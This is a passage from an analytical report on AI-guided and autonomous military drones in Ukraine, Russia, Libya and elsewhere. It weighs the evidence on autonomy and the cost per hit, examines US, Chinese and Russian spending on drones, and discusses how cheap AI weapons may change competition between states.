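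Ukraine also uses AI to steer interceptor drones into incoming Russian ones. This use is easier to defend on humanitarian grounds because the target is a machine in the air. The effort was still small in mid-2026. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Low, 2026), a blog post introducing a New York Times report, says that AI-driven systems had destroyed dozens of Russian drones. By comparison, Info.sk reports that Ukrainian air defences stopped 636 drones in a single large attack.

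### What a hit costs

A guided drone costs more than an ordinary one, but an army needs fewer of them for each hit. The average cost of a hit is:

(drone cost + guidance cost) / hit rate

The example below assumes a $500 drone, which is within Steckler's range, and uses his $300 price for The Fourth Law's guidance module. The company had earlier told CSIS that the module cost $50 to $100. The hit rates are the midpoints of the ranges from the interviews.

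| Case | Drone and guidance | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot, no guidance | $500 | 15% | $3,333 |
| Guidance, at the claimed hit rate | $800 | 75% | $1,067 |
| Guidance, at half the claimed hit rate | $800 | 37.5% | $2,133 |
| Highly skilled pilot, no guidance | $500 | 40% | $1,250 |

At the claimed hit rate, guidance cuts the cost of a hit by about 68 percent. If the true rate is half as high, the cost of a hit doubles and the saving falls to 36 percent. For a typical pilot, guidance saves money at any hit rate above 24 percent.

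The case is much weaker for the best pilots. If a pilot already hits 40 percent of the time, the $300 module saves money only if it raises the hit rate above 64 percent. With a $100 module, the threshold is 48 percent. So an army might reasonably give guided drones to its newer crews and leave its best pilots with ordinary ones, except where jamming is heavy.

These sums leave out the crew, the reconnaissance and the time spent on failed attacks. Including them would strengthen the case for guidance. CSIS reports that guided drones can do in one or two attempts what otherwise takes eight or nine. Fewer attempts give the enemy fewer chances to find the crew, and drone pilots have become prime targets in this war. On the other hand, the sums count every hit as equally useful, although a drone may only damage a tank and leave another crew to destroy it.

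A newcomer could probably get part of the saving without a battlefield dataset. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, trained its targeting software on openly available data and says it recognises soldiers, civilian cars and various military vehicles. Fitting the kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, according to CSIS. Developers also have to keep retraining such software as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. CSIS reports that rivals can copy a captured module's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software considerably slower to copy.

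### Russia's cheap and expensive drones

People still do much of the work of operating Russia's Lancet, a well-known "AI" weapon. According to Bondar, a reconnaissance drone usually finds possible targets, then the crew at a ground station picks one and sends its position to the Lancet. One operator said in an interview that he can then switch on a feature called "Ira", which handles the final approach. The Lancet is therefore semi-autonomous in normal use, even if its software could do more.

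ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, has also said that it hit fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's. They might be wrong, since footage alone rarely shows whether a person or software was steering.

The Molniya is much cheaper than the Lancet. Bondar gives a reported initial cost of about $300, and about $5,000 for a reconnaissance version with better optics and a satellite link, against an estimated $50,000 for a Lancet. Volunteers and civilian engineers first built the Molniya in garages, and reports of its use in battle began in May 2024. The Russian state then paid to expand production. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, but launch counts do not show which weapon did more damage.

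Every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone comes with basic terminal guidance. Russia has gone further in this than Ukraine had in 2024, when guidance was still rare. The software is very simple, which suggests that an army can use AI guidance widely without being near the frontier of AI research.

Kronshtadt, a more established Russian company, was much less successful. From 2021 it promoted a large combat drone that would command a swarm of up to ten smaller ones, but Bondar found no verifiable evidence that any such swarm had reached the battlefield. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

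The Molniya's history partly supports the fear that armed groups could build AI weapons, because volunteers designed it outside the arms industry. But they worked in a large industrial country whose government later gave the project money and a manufacturer. Russia also had volunteer drone schools, such as Project Archangel, which opened centres in roughly 20 cities and taught courses of two to three months. A group without this help might build a dozen drones and then be unable to produce more.

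### What recovered parts show

Wreckage is more reliable than advertising as evidence of where a weapon's parts came from. Bondar examined data on 705 components for AI functions, such as processors, memory and sensors, from Russian unmanned systems. American companies accounted for 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies supplied less than 9 percent of the total.

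The count covers only the parts that matter for AI, so it doesn't contradict the picture of drones as a Chinese product. For example, the V2U, a Russian attack drone, has a Chinese motor, speed controllers and power supply, according to *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*, an article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. Its main computing module is American. A company's nationality is also weak evidence of where its chips were made or who sold them to Russia.

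The American module is a Jetson Orin, a small commercial Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. For a while it was uncertain whether the Molniya used it too. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed the chip in a recovered drone. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that New York Times reporters later photographed the modules in two wrecks and that Nvidia confirmed what they were. Nvidia had no obvious reason to want its product in that story, so its confirmation is stronger evidence than another statement from either army.

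Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. Export controls may have made the module more expensive or slower to get, but they did not keep it out of Russian weapons. It will be hard to stop any determined customer from getting a computer that ordinary developers can buy.

A module costing a few hundred dollars would roughly double the reported initial cost of the Molniya, one of the cheapest drones. Russia may therefore have to choose between many drones with simple guidance and fewer drones with more capable computers.

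### Drones that may choose their own targets

The V2U drone is the strongest candidate for an autonomous weapon in regular Russian use. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said its key feature was the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). But UNITED24 Media reported that operators could also take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile network, so Ukraine could not tell from the first drones it recovered how Russia was using them.

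Later wreckage strengthened the case for autonomy. According to Bondar, V2Us from June and July 2025 carried modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. Nobody could have steered the later drones from the ground. She concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat.

Claims that the V2U works in swarms are less well supported. Russia has reportedly used it in groups of two to around half a dozen (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). In one reported case from May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. Bondar treats this as a sign of group decision-making, but V2Us still had modems the following month, so an operator could in principle have redirected them. She also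 suggests that the drones may recognise one another by wing markings, but says nobody can confirm this inference.

A strike on Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 provides more detailed evidence. A Molniya crashed near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Kramer, Ukrainian experts and officials believe that operators sent the drone to that station and that it was meant to choose its exact target, probably a propane tank, by itself. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas, emitted no radio signals, and carried the Nvidia module. Ukrainian officials also say that the module was not encrypted, so they could view the terrain images it used to navigate and read code showing what kinds of target the software could recognise.

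The Nvidia module, which Bondar told the Times was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, is also useful for ordinary terminal guidance. The missing antenna is stronger evidence of autonomy, because a pilot cannot mark a target without a video link. But a drone without an antenna could also be flying to fixed coordinates. The code would rule this out, but the public depends on Ukrainian officials for an account of what it contains.

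The evidence about this particular drone also has gaps. Meduza points out that the drone's wreckage does not appear in the Times article, and the reporters photographed modules from two other drones. The drone also hit a wall before reaching the station, so the crash cannot show which target it had selected. The Ukrainian account is still quite likely right, given how many similar wrecks investigators found, but it is not independently proven.

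Under the American policy, a drone sent to a particular petrol station might still count as semi-autonomous, like one sent against a particular column of tanks. News reports called the drone "fully autonomous", which reasonably describes the last part of its flight, but a person had chosen where to send it.

Ukraine may have gone further two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) summarises a claim that drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone maker, Kokhanovskyy, who said that "everything it sees will be killed". If these accounts are right, the drones could attack anything in an area, so they would clearly count as autonomous under the American definition.

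The claim comes from only one source, a senior figure in the industry. He said that the drones had no connection and sent back no video. If so, people must have learned of the deaths some other way, such as from another drone watching the area, but the published accounts include no such footage. CSIS had concluded in March 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. That conclusion was reasonable on the public evidence, but armies can keep a test secret for years.

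Ukraine has since acknowledged testing drones that choose their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, discussed the tests in an interview. According to Meduza, no deaths from them have been reported.

Such a weapon appeals to armies because it has no pilot to train or protect and no radio link to jam. It's much less clear how well these weapons perform. Some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and the published accounts do not give a hit rate. The cost example above cannot simply be applied to autonomous weapons, which may hit less often than drones with terminal guidance because finding the right target is harder than following one that a pilot has marked.

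### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Until these reports, the most famous claim about an autonomous weapon attacking people came from Libya. In 2020 the Government of National Accord, backed by Turkey, pushed back the forces of General Khalifa Haftar. Turkey had supplied the government with the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM.

A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, described the fighting in a much-quoted paragraph. It said that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

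Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported this, with the caveat "if confirmed", as an attack on soldiers by a drone that can select its own targets. The panel's paragraph does not establish that much. The word "or" leaves open which weapons carried out any given attack. The paragraph describes an ability to attack without a data link, but gives no time, place or victim for an attack in which a Kargu-2 used that ability. The panel's phrase "remotely engaged" would fit a weapon under a pilot's control at least as well.

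STM denied that the Kargu-2 could carry out autonomous strikes, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). A company in its position would probably deny it either way, so the denial is weak evidence. The fairest reading is that Turkey sent the Kargu-2 to Libya and the panel believed it could attack autonomously, but nobody has publicly shown that it did.

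The panel called Turkey's advanced technology a decisive element in the government's defeat of Haftar in western Libya. That technology included warships, air defence systems, large armed drones, jammers and modern artillery, and Turkish advisers helped to plan the operations. Haftar's soldiers had no training in defending themselves against such weapons and usually retreated in disarray. It is unclear how much the Kargu-2 contributed. The weak government became much stronger because a well-equipped state came to its aid, much as Simpson says Soviet support spread the Kalashnikov.

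### Other states and armed groups

Turkey's case therefore remains unresolved, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues include it among the countries with AI-enabled weapon systems. The evidence on other smaller states is uneven, and ordinary drones are easy to miscount as AI weapons.

Iran's Shahed-136 normally flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, which requires no AI. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* describes a newer version with an Nvidia module and software that steers it onto its target. Some experts thought this version might have come complete from Iran. If so, Iran has built AI terminal guidance into one of the world's most widely copied drones. But the report relies on Ukrainian sources, and Russia might have added the module itself.

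The UN Panel of Experts on Libya listed the Israeli radar-seeking Harpy among the weapons that reached the government side. The original Harpy does not depend on machine learning, so its appearance in Libya is evidence about the spread of autonomous weapons, but not about AI.

India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones in May 2025, so both have drones and are willing to use them against a nuclear-armed neighbour. The attacks alone don't establish whether software guided any of the drones onto a target, nor would a manufacturer's claim that its drones use AI.

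The same caution applies to armed groups. The Houthis in Yemen, Hezbollah in Lebanon, the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan, resistance groups in Myanmar and several Mexican cartels have all used drones as weapons. A pilot with a video link or a drone flying to fixed coordinates could account for such attacks, so the attacks alone do not show that these groups use AI guidance. Confirming that would require a recovered computer with its software, or equally direct evidence. The Kargu-2 case shows that relying on weaker evidence can lead to unsupported claims.

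Armed groups may also have less use for terminal guidance than Russia and Ukraine do. It helps most when the target is moving or jamming is heavy. A cartel attacking a rival's house faces neither problem, so an ordinary drone will often be enough. A group fighting an army with good jammers has much more reason to want guidance, so the spread of jamming equipment may be a better early sign of demand than the number of drones a group owns.

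## How much are the major powers investing in AI weapons?

Russia and Ukraine have learned to use AI-guided drones in battle at prices a small state could afford. The United States has published the largest budgets but has much less experience with these drones. Its budgets are hard to interpret because none has a category that matches AI weapons.

### Why totals mislead

An American weapons programme gets its money in stages. The president requests an amount, Congress authorises the programme in one law and appropriates the money in another, and the Pentagon then obligates the money by signing contracts. News reports usually give the requested amount, which does not commit the government to spending it.

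Money that Congress approves can go unused for a long time. In 2025 Congress approved roughly $150 billion in one-off extra defence funding, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had obligated only 50 percent of it almost a year later.

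Drone budgets also include many machines that are not AI weapons. The Pentagon counts autonomous and remotely operated systems together, so its total includes the full cost of aircraft that pilots fly by remote control. The Navy's share includes the MQ-25, an unmanned tanker that refuels fighter jets.

Drone budgets leave out much of the money for decision-support systems. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's plans for 2027 include $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, separate from the money for drones. Some of it might support targeting software, but the total doesn't show how much.

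The money is also spread across many budget lines. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) describes an analysis that searched budget documents for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated". Such a search would miss a targeting programme whose documents use other words. It would also miss classified programmes, which is an even bigger problem for China and Russia.

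### The American request for 2026

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems in US fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the first time it had given them their own section in the budget. In DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*, a senior official divides the request into $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems, $210 million for ground vehicles and $1.2 billion for software and other technology that helps the systems work together. These amounts add up to about $13.2 billion, so the official presumably rounded them or left something out.

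Aircraft account for about 70 percent of the Pentagon's request for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Software, the part most clearly about AI, accounts for about 9 percent, although some of the aircraft money presumably pays for AI too. The whole defence request was $1.01 trillion, according to CDO Magazine (2025), so these systems made up about 1.3 percent of it. The Pentagon requested another $3.1 billion for defences against drones.

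The growth of this spending is hard to measure because the category was new. The Navy's part, one of the few that allow a comparison, rose by $2.2 billion in a year to $5.3 billion, an increase of about 70 percent. But some budget lines fell. Defense One (2025) reported that the request for the core technologies of unmanned underwater vehicles fell from $114.2 million to $47.1 million, while the request for large unmanned submarines rose from $6.9 million to $185 million because of one-time funding.

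### From Replicator to a $55 billion request

Replicator, the Biden administration's programme for cheap autonomous systems, aimed to deliver thousands of them by August 2025 but delivered only hundreds. A lack of money probably does not explain the whole shortfall. The Pentagon requested $500 million for Replicator in fiscal 2025 alone, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. The Switchblade, which made up most of the deliveries, costs roughly $100,000, so the full $500 million would buy about 5,000 of them.

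The Trump administration folded Replicator into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. DAWG operates under US Special Operations Command, according to DroneXL (2026). It received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 242 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The request is nearly as large as the $57.2 billion requested for the entire Marine Corps, according to the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset's *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*.

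The 242-fold increase greatly exaggerates how much American spending on drones would grow. The 2026 figure covers one small office, but a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the new request was for "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, maintenance and training. The office would also have up to five years to spend that money, though it could spend it in two if necessary.

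DefenseScoop (2026) makes a fairer comparison by including all the money requested for drones and counter-drone systems in each year. The 2026 requests total $16.5 billion. For 2027, the *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, lists $53.6 billion for what it calls drone dominance and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. The total of $74.2 billion is about 4.5 times the 2026 figure.

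If the Pentagon spread the $53.6 billion evenly over five years and spent the rest in one, the 2027 total would be about $31 billion, or 1.9 times the 2026 figure. If it spread the $53.6 billion over two years, the total would be about $47 billion, or 2.9 times. American plans therefore call for drone spending to rise to between about two and four and a half times its 2026 level, which is still a very large increase in one year.

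The Pentagon has said little about what it would buy with the $53.6 billion. The budget overview divides the money into five areas but doesn't give an amount for any of them. One area, "collaborative autonomy", is clearly about AI. The others are supplying troops under attack, preparing forces, defending against autonomous systems, and making purchases meant to assure manufacturers of steady demand.

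Officials have described the plan differently. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told reporters that the money was for rapid innovation, and that the Pentagon does not usually buy a large lot of one item with research funds. The official who spoke to Task & Purpose expected most of the spending in the first years to go to purchases, operations and training, with less money later to keep production lines open without making too many drones. Both accounts could be true if the office buys many small batches rather than stockpiling a single standard drone.

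Senator Roger Wicker has said DAWG would lead on larger attack drones and small unmanned boats, while a separate programme called Drone Dominance would focus on small FPV drones. The budget overview, however, uses "drone dominance" for the whole $53.6 billion.

### What Congress had approved by December 2026

Congress had not approved the $54.6 billion by early December 2026. The Pentagon had put $53.6 billion of it into a planned reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain spending with a simple majority, so Republicans would not need Democratic votes. The Pentagon's acting budget chief, Jules Hurst, said reconciliation also gave the department more time to spend the money, which suits a technology that changes quickly.

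But nearly all of DAWG's money depended on one additional $350 billion bill. In early December, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that the bill appeared to have reached a dead end. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress and would take control in January.

The annual authorisation law, which sets defence policy and what the Pentagon may spend money on, was also unfinished. The House passed its version in July without the $350 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate failed to start debate on its own version that month, and the law firm Akin still listed the bill as unfinished in *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), posted on 3 December.

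The appropriations bills contained much less for DAWG than the Pentagon wanted. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*, and called the Pentagon's reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". In November, Senate Republicans released a draft that provided $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the draft, *Defense, 2027*, includes an "additional" $3 billion for DAWG. It is unclear whether this is on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, so the draft would give the office either $3 billion or $4 billion, about 5 to 7 percent of what the Pentagon asked for.

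None of the twelve spending bills for 2027 had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). At 2026 levels, DAWG would get roughly $225.9 million for a full year. The White House was preparing for another stopgap until 31 March 2027.

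DAWG's share of the defence budget therefore depends greatly on the stage of the budget process. The request was 3.6 percent of the $1.5 trillion that the White House (2026) sought for defence. The House committee's $1 billion was less than 0.1 percent of its $1.1 trillion bill, and even $4 billion would be less than 0.4 percent of the Senate's bill. The $225.9 million for 2026 was about 0.02 percent of that year's total.

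Congress could still move more of the request into the regular budget. But Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warns that if the reconciliation bill fails, lawmakers will have to rewrite much of the regular budget to make room for drones, missile defence, munitions and other programmes.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, to speed up the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the American military. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it would have "service-like authorities". Services such as the Army buy equipment and train people, while combatant commands direct operations. The new command is meant to do some of both, so that the people who use drones have more influence over which ones the Pentagon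 buys.

Project Agincourt, a small team under Hegseth, has a year to set up the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the deadlines they set in a memo issued on 30 November. By 4 December, the team was to send out guidance and direct the services to create career fields for robotics. It was to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command is supposed to reach initial operational capability, meaning it can begin some of its work, by 1 October 2027.

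Vincent notes that a new combatant command must be approved by law. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate committee's version of the authorisation bill would provide this approval. That bill was stalled, however. If Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The Pentagon might therefore meet its date with a weaker organisation than Hegseth announced.

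The command would address a problem that larger budgets alone do not solve. Separate careers for drone specialists are the kind of organisational change that Horowitz expects old militaries to find hard. But reorganisation can also cause delays. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had already put unmanned systems under a single portfolio manager in July. The new command will have to divide the work with that manager, DAWG and the services.

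### Does China spend as much as the United States?

Little public evidence supports the claim that Chinese and American spending on AI weapons is about equal. In *US, China race to build AI weapons*, an April 2026 New York Times report, Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian write that some researchers consider the amounts comparable. They do not name the researchers, give a figure for China or explain how anyone calculated one. They note that budgets are classified.

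Outside researchers can estimate China's spending on military AI by adding up the contracts that military buyers make public. This method counts real purchases, but it omits secret ones, and researchers have to decide which contracts count as AI. They can also multiply the official defence budget by an assumed share for AI, but the estimate is only as reliable as that assumption. Factories and aircraft on display give some idea of physical output, but researchers then have to guess the prices and cannot see the software.

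Whether the two countries' spending is "comparable" also depends on which American figure one uses. If China spent $10 billion a year on military drones, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be about 44 times DAWG's 2026 budget, three-quarters of the Pentagon's total 2026 request for autonomous and remotely operated systems, and less than a fifth of DAWG's 2027 request.

The same money would probably buy more in China than in the United States, because China dominates the commercial drone market and can use factories that civilian customers have largely paid for. The Pentagon, by contrast, wants $113.1 billion for the US defence industry, partly to build up manufacturing and supplies of critical minerals. Frenkel and colleagues report that China also uses financial incentives to draw private companies into military AI. Some of that support may not appear in its defence budget.

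At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed several models of drones built to fly alongside fighter jets. Three American officials told the New York Times that the Pentagon had concluded its own programme was behind. The parade showed that the aircraft exist, but not how well their software works. The officials may be right, although officials who want a bigger budget have a reason to emphasise a lag. Many of the Chinese experts in CSET's older study thought China was behind the United States.

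American officials also say that China is developing systems that would let dozens of drones coordinate an attack without human input. This development counts as investment, but it is weak evidence of what Chinese forces could do today. Anduril, an American defence company, started making similar drones in Ohio three months ahead of schedule, partly to close the gap with China.

### Russia, Europe, India and Israel

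Russia is probably the clearest example of how little a total budget reveals. Its Molniya-2 and Lancet drones both have some AI guidance. At the prices and September 2025 launch rates that Bondar reported, a year's supply would cost about $8 million for Molniya-2s and $240 million for Lancets. Together that is less than 2 percent of the Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomous and remotely operated systems.

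This estimate is very rough. It uses an initial price for the Molniya, relies on a single month that may not be typical, and leaves out research, factories and crews. But even if the true cost were five times as high, it would be less than a tenth of the American request.

Russia also produces millions of ordinary drones a year, and American officials told the New York Times that it was ahead of the United States in building factories for advanced ones. According to Verkkouutiset, Russia and Ukraine each already have the kind of drone warfare command that the Pentagon now wants.

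Useful totals for other countries are even harder to find. Frenkel and colleagues report that India and Israel are investing in military AI, and that France, Germany, Britain and Poland are rearming because they doubt America's commitment to NATO. Rearmament may pay for tanks, ammunition and barracks as well as AI weapons, so a larger European defence budget is weak evidence of investment in AI. Israel may also benefit from American money, because the House and Senate authorisation bills would create a joint initiative with Israel to develop and test defence technology, though neither bill had become law.

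### The main figures

Each amount below is for a single US fiscal year unless otherwise noted. Several amounts overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice.

| Year | What is counted | Amount | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | US: Replicator | $500 million | Requested | Task & Purpose |
| 2025 law | US: one-off defence funding of all kinds | About $150 billion | Enacted; half obligated almost a year later | MeriTalk; Senate Appropriations Committee |
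| 2026 | US: autonomous and remotely operated systems | $13.4 billion | Requested | DefenseScoop |
| 2026 | US: defences against drones | $3.1 billion | Requested | DefenseScoop |
| 2026 | US: DAWG | $225.9 million | Enacted | Breaking Defense |
| 2027 | US: DAWG | $54.6 billion, most of it available for up to five years | Requested | Breaking Defense; Task & Purpose |
| 2027 | US: other autonomous and remotely operated systems, with some counter-drone systems | $20.6 billion | Requested | Department of War |
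| 2027 | US: DAWG, House bill | $1 billion | Approved in committee, not enacted | MeriTalk |
| 2027 | US: drones and counter-drone systems, Senate draft | $6.2 billion, including $3 billion for DAWG | Draft, not enacted | Senate Appropriations Committee |
| 2026 | China: AI weapons and related systems | "Comparable" to the US; no figure | Estimated, method not given | Frenkel and colleagues |
| September 2025 | Russia: Molniya-2 and Lancet launches | About 2,200 and 400 | Estimated from reports | Bondar |

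### Priority and capability

The American request shows that the Trump administration gives drones a high priority. The $74 billion for drones and counter-drone systems is slightly more than the $71.4 billion it wants for the whole nuclear force, and about four times the $17.9 billion it wants for the Golden Dome missile defence system. The administration put drone funding in a bill that might not pass, but Golden Dome and critical munitions were in the same bill, and Hurst said that the Pentagon had deliberately put "a lot of high priority things" there.

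Congress seems to agree on increasing funding but not on the amount. Even the House committee's $1 billion would be more than four times what DAWG received in 2026. The Senate committee wants to pay for drones through the regular budget because it thinks companies will invest in factories only if they expect orders every year. Its members may therefore prefer a smaller annual sum to a single large one. Support also varies between programmes. A House committee cut nearly $137 million from research on the Air Force's drone wingmen, which are meant to fly with piloted fighters, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

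Budgets are a poor guide to capability. A Senate committee criticised the Pentagon for its "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in training and doctrine, and more money for hardware does not fix that by itself. A budget also does not show whether a drone can find its target through jamming and smoke.

A spending total does not show how many drones a country will get, because prices differ so much. At Ukraine's rate of about 9,000 drones a day, DAWG's $54.6 billion request would last about sixteen and a half years if each drone cost $1,000, but only about two months if each cost $100,000, like a Switchblade. These figures are not forecasts, because a Switchblade and an FPV drone are not interchangeable and DAWG would also buy boats, software and training. But the price the Pentagon pays for each drone could easily matter more than whether Congress grants the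 full request.

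## Does easy access change how militaries compete?

Cheap AI weapons could change which states compete and how, if the price of a drone can matter more than the size of a military budget. Writers on the subject expect five changes: more states will be able to compete, technical leads will get shorter, cheap weapons will threaten expensive forces, private companies will gain influence, and governments that expect to lose fewer soldiers will find it easier to start wars.

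### More states can compete

Horowitz applied his adoption-capacity theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He argues that a technology with only military uses, such as stealth, tends to spread slowly, especially if it is complex and expensive. But when companies can make money from a technology, they sell it abroad and foreign firms hurry to copy it. Railways spread this way in the 19th century. Armies valued them for moving troops, but companies built dense networks around the world to ship goods, so no army could keep an advantage in railways for long.

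Horowitz expects states such as Australia, Canada, Israel and many European countries to benefit, rather than the warlords and terrorists of the 2015 open letter. These states are rich but have small populations or high wages. They often struggle to recruit soldiers, so machines that can do a soldier's work appeal to them.

Some evidence supports the prediction. The Israeli Harpy was the main loitering munition in service until about 2015, but in 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues cited a count of at least 24 models in 16 countries. These models vary a lot in sophistication. They also reported that few countries had deployed most kinds of autonomous weapon, and only in small numbers. So the number of countries with a loitering munition grew much faster than the number that rely on one in war.

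Horowitz also describes a future in which access narrows because training the best models costs more than most countries can pay. In that case, AI would increase the advantage of rich countries. By 2026 both of his scenarios had partly come true, since only a few companies could train frontier models but almost anyone could get the small models that steer drones. A middle-sized state can therefore become a much more serious opponent for its neighbours without becoming a rival to the United States or China.

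### Technical leads get shorter

A state gains less from being first if its rivals can follow quickly. Training a model may take a great deal of computing power, but running it takes far less, so a rival that buys, downloads or steals the finished model can use it without doing the training. Leads in hardware have already been short in the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, where each side can copy a captured guidance module within weeks.

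Governments that are ahead will probably try to keep their lead by restricting exports, publications and foreign researchers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think these restrictions would do little to stop autonomous weapons from spreading and could backfire. They cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who became the father of China's rocket programme.

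A military that learns to use a technology well can keep its lead long after rivals have the same technology. European states all had railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-19th century, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used carrier planes mainly as spotters for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned carriers into mobile airfields. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent. Likewise, a rival that copies a drone in weeks may need years to build units that use it well.

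Some military software also has no close civilian equivalent. Companies can already fly hundreds of drones in formation, but a military swarm has to reorganise itself while the enemy is shooting down some of its drones. If only military laboratories work on that problem, the first state to solve it could stay ahead for quite a while. Basic terminal guidance, which even the Molniya has, is unlikely to give anyone such a lead.

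### Cheap weapons threaten expensive forces

Since the Second World War, rich militaries have tended to buy a few excellent machines rather than many ordinary ones. Horowitz thought AI could make quantity important again, because many cheap machines that coordinate well might overwhelm a few expensive ones.

The best example is Ukraine's use of explosive drone boats against Russian warships in the Black Sea. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that Ukraine had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on the boats and had sunk or damaged warships worth hundreds of millions. On these rough figures, Russia lost about ten dollars for every dollar Ukraine spent.

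But people steered those boats by remote control, according to The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), which carries the same New York Times reporting as Frenkel and colleagues. The attacks are therefore good evidence about cheap weapons but little evidence about AI. Terminal guidance could help such boats when the enemy jams their control links, but Ukraine did much of this damage without it.

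*Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'* (Harper, 2026) reports a September speech in which General Dan Caine, America's most senior officer, said that AI-guided FPV drones give small units in Ukraine "affordable precision". He said "the price of lethal exchange is decreasing day over day", though he gave no figures. He wants American forces to keep expensive weapons alongside cheap ones in a "high-low mix".

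The present advantage of cheap attackers may not last, because it depends on defenders being slow to find cheap weapons of their own. At illustrative prices, a ship that fires a $1 million missile at a $50,000 drone spends far more than the attacker even if it hits, but it would spend far less if it stopped the drone with a $3,000 interceptor.

### Private companies gain influence

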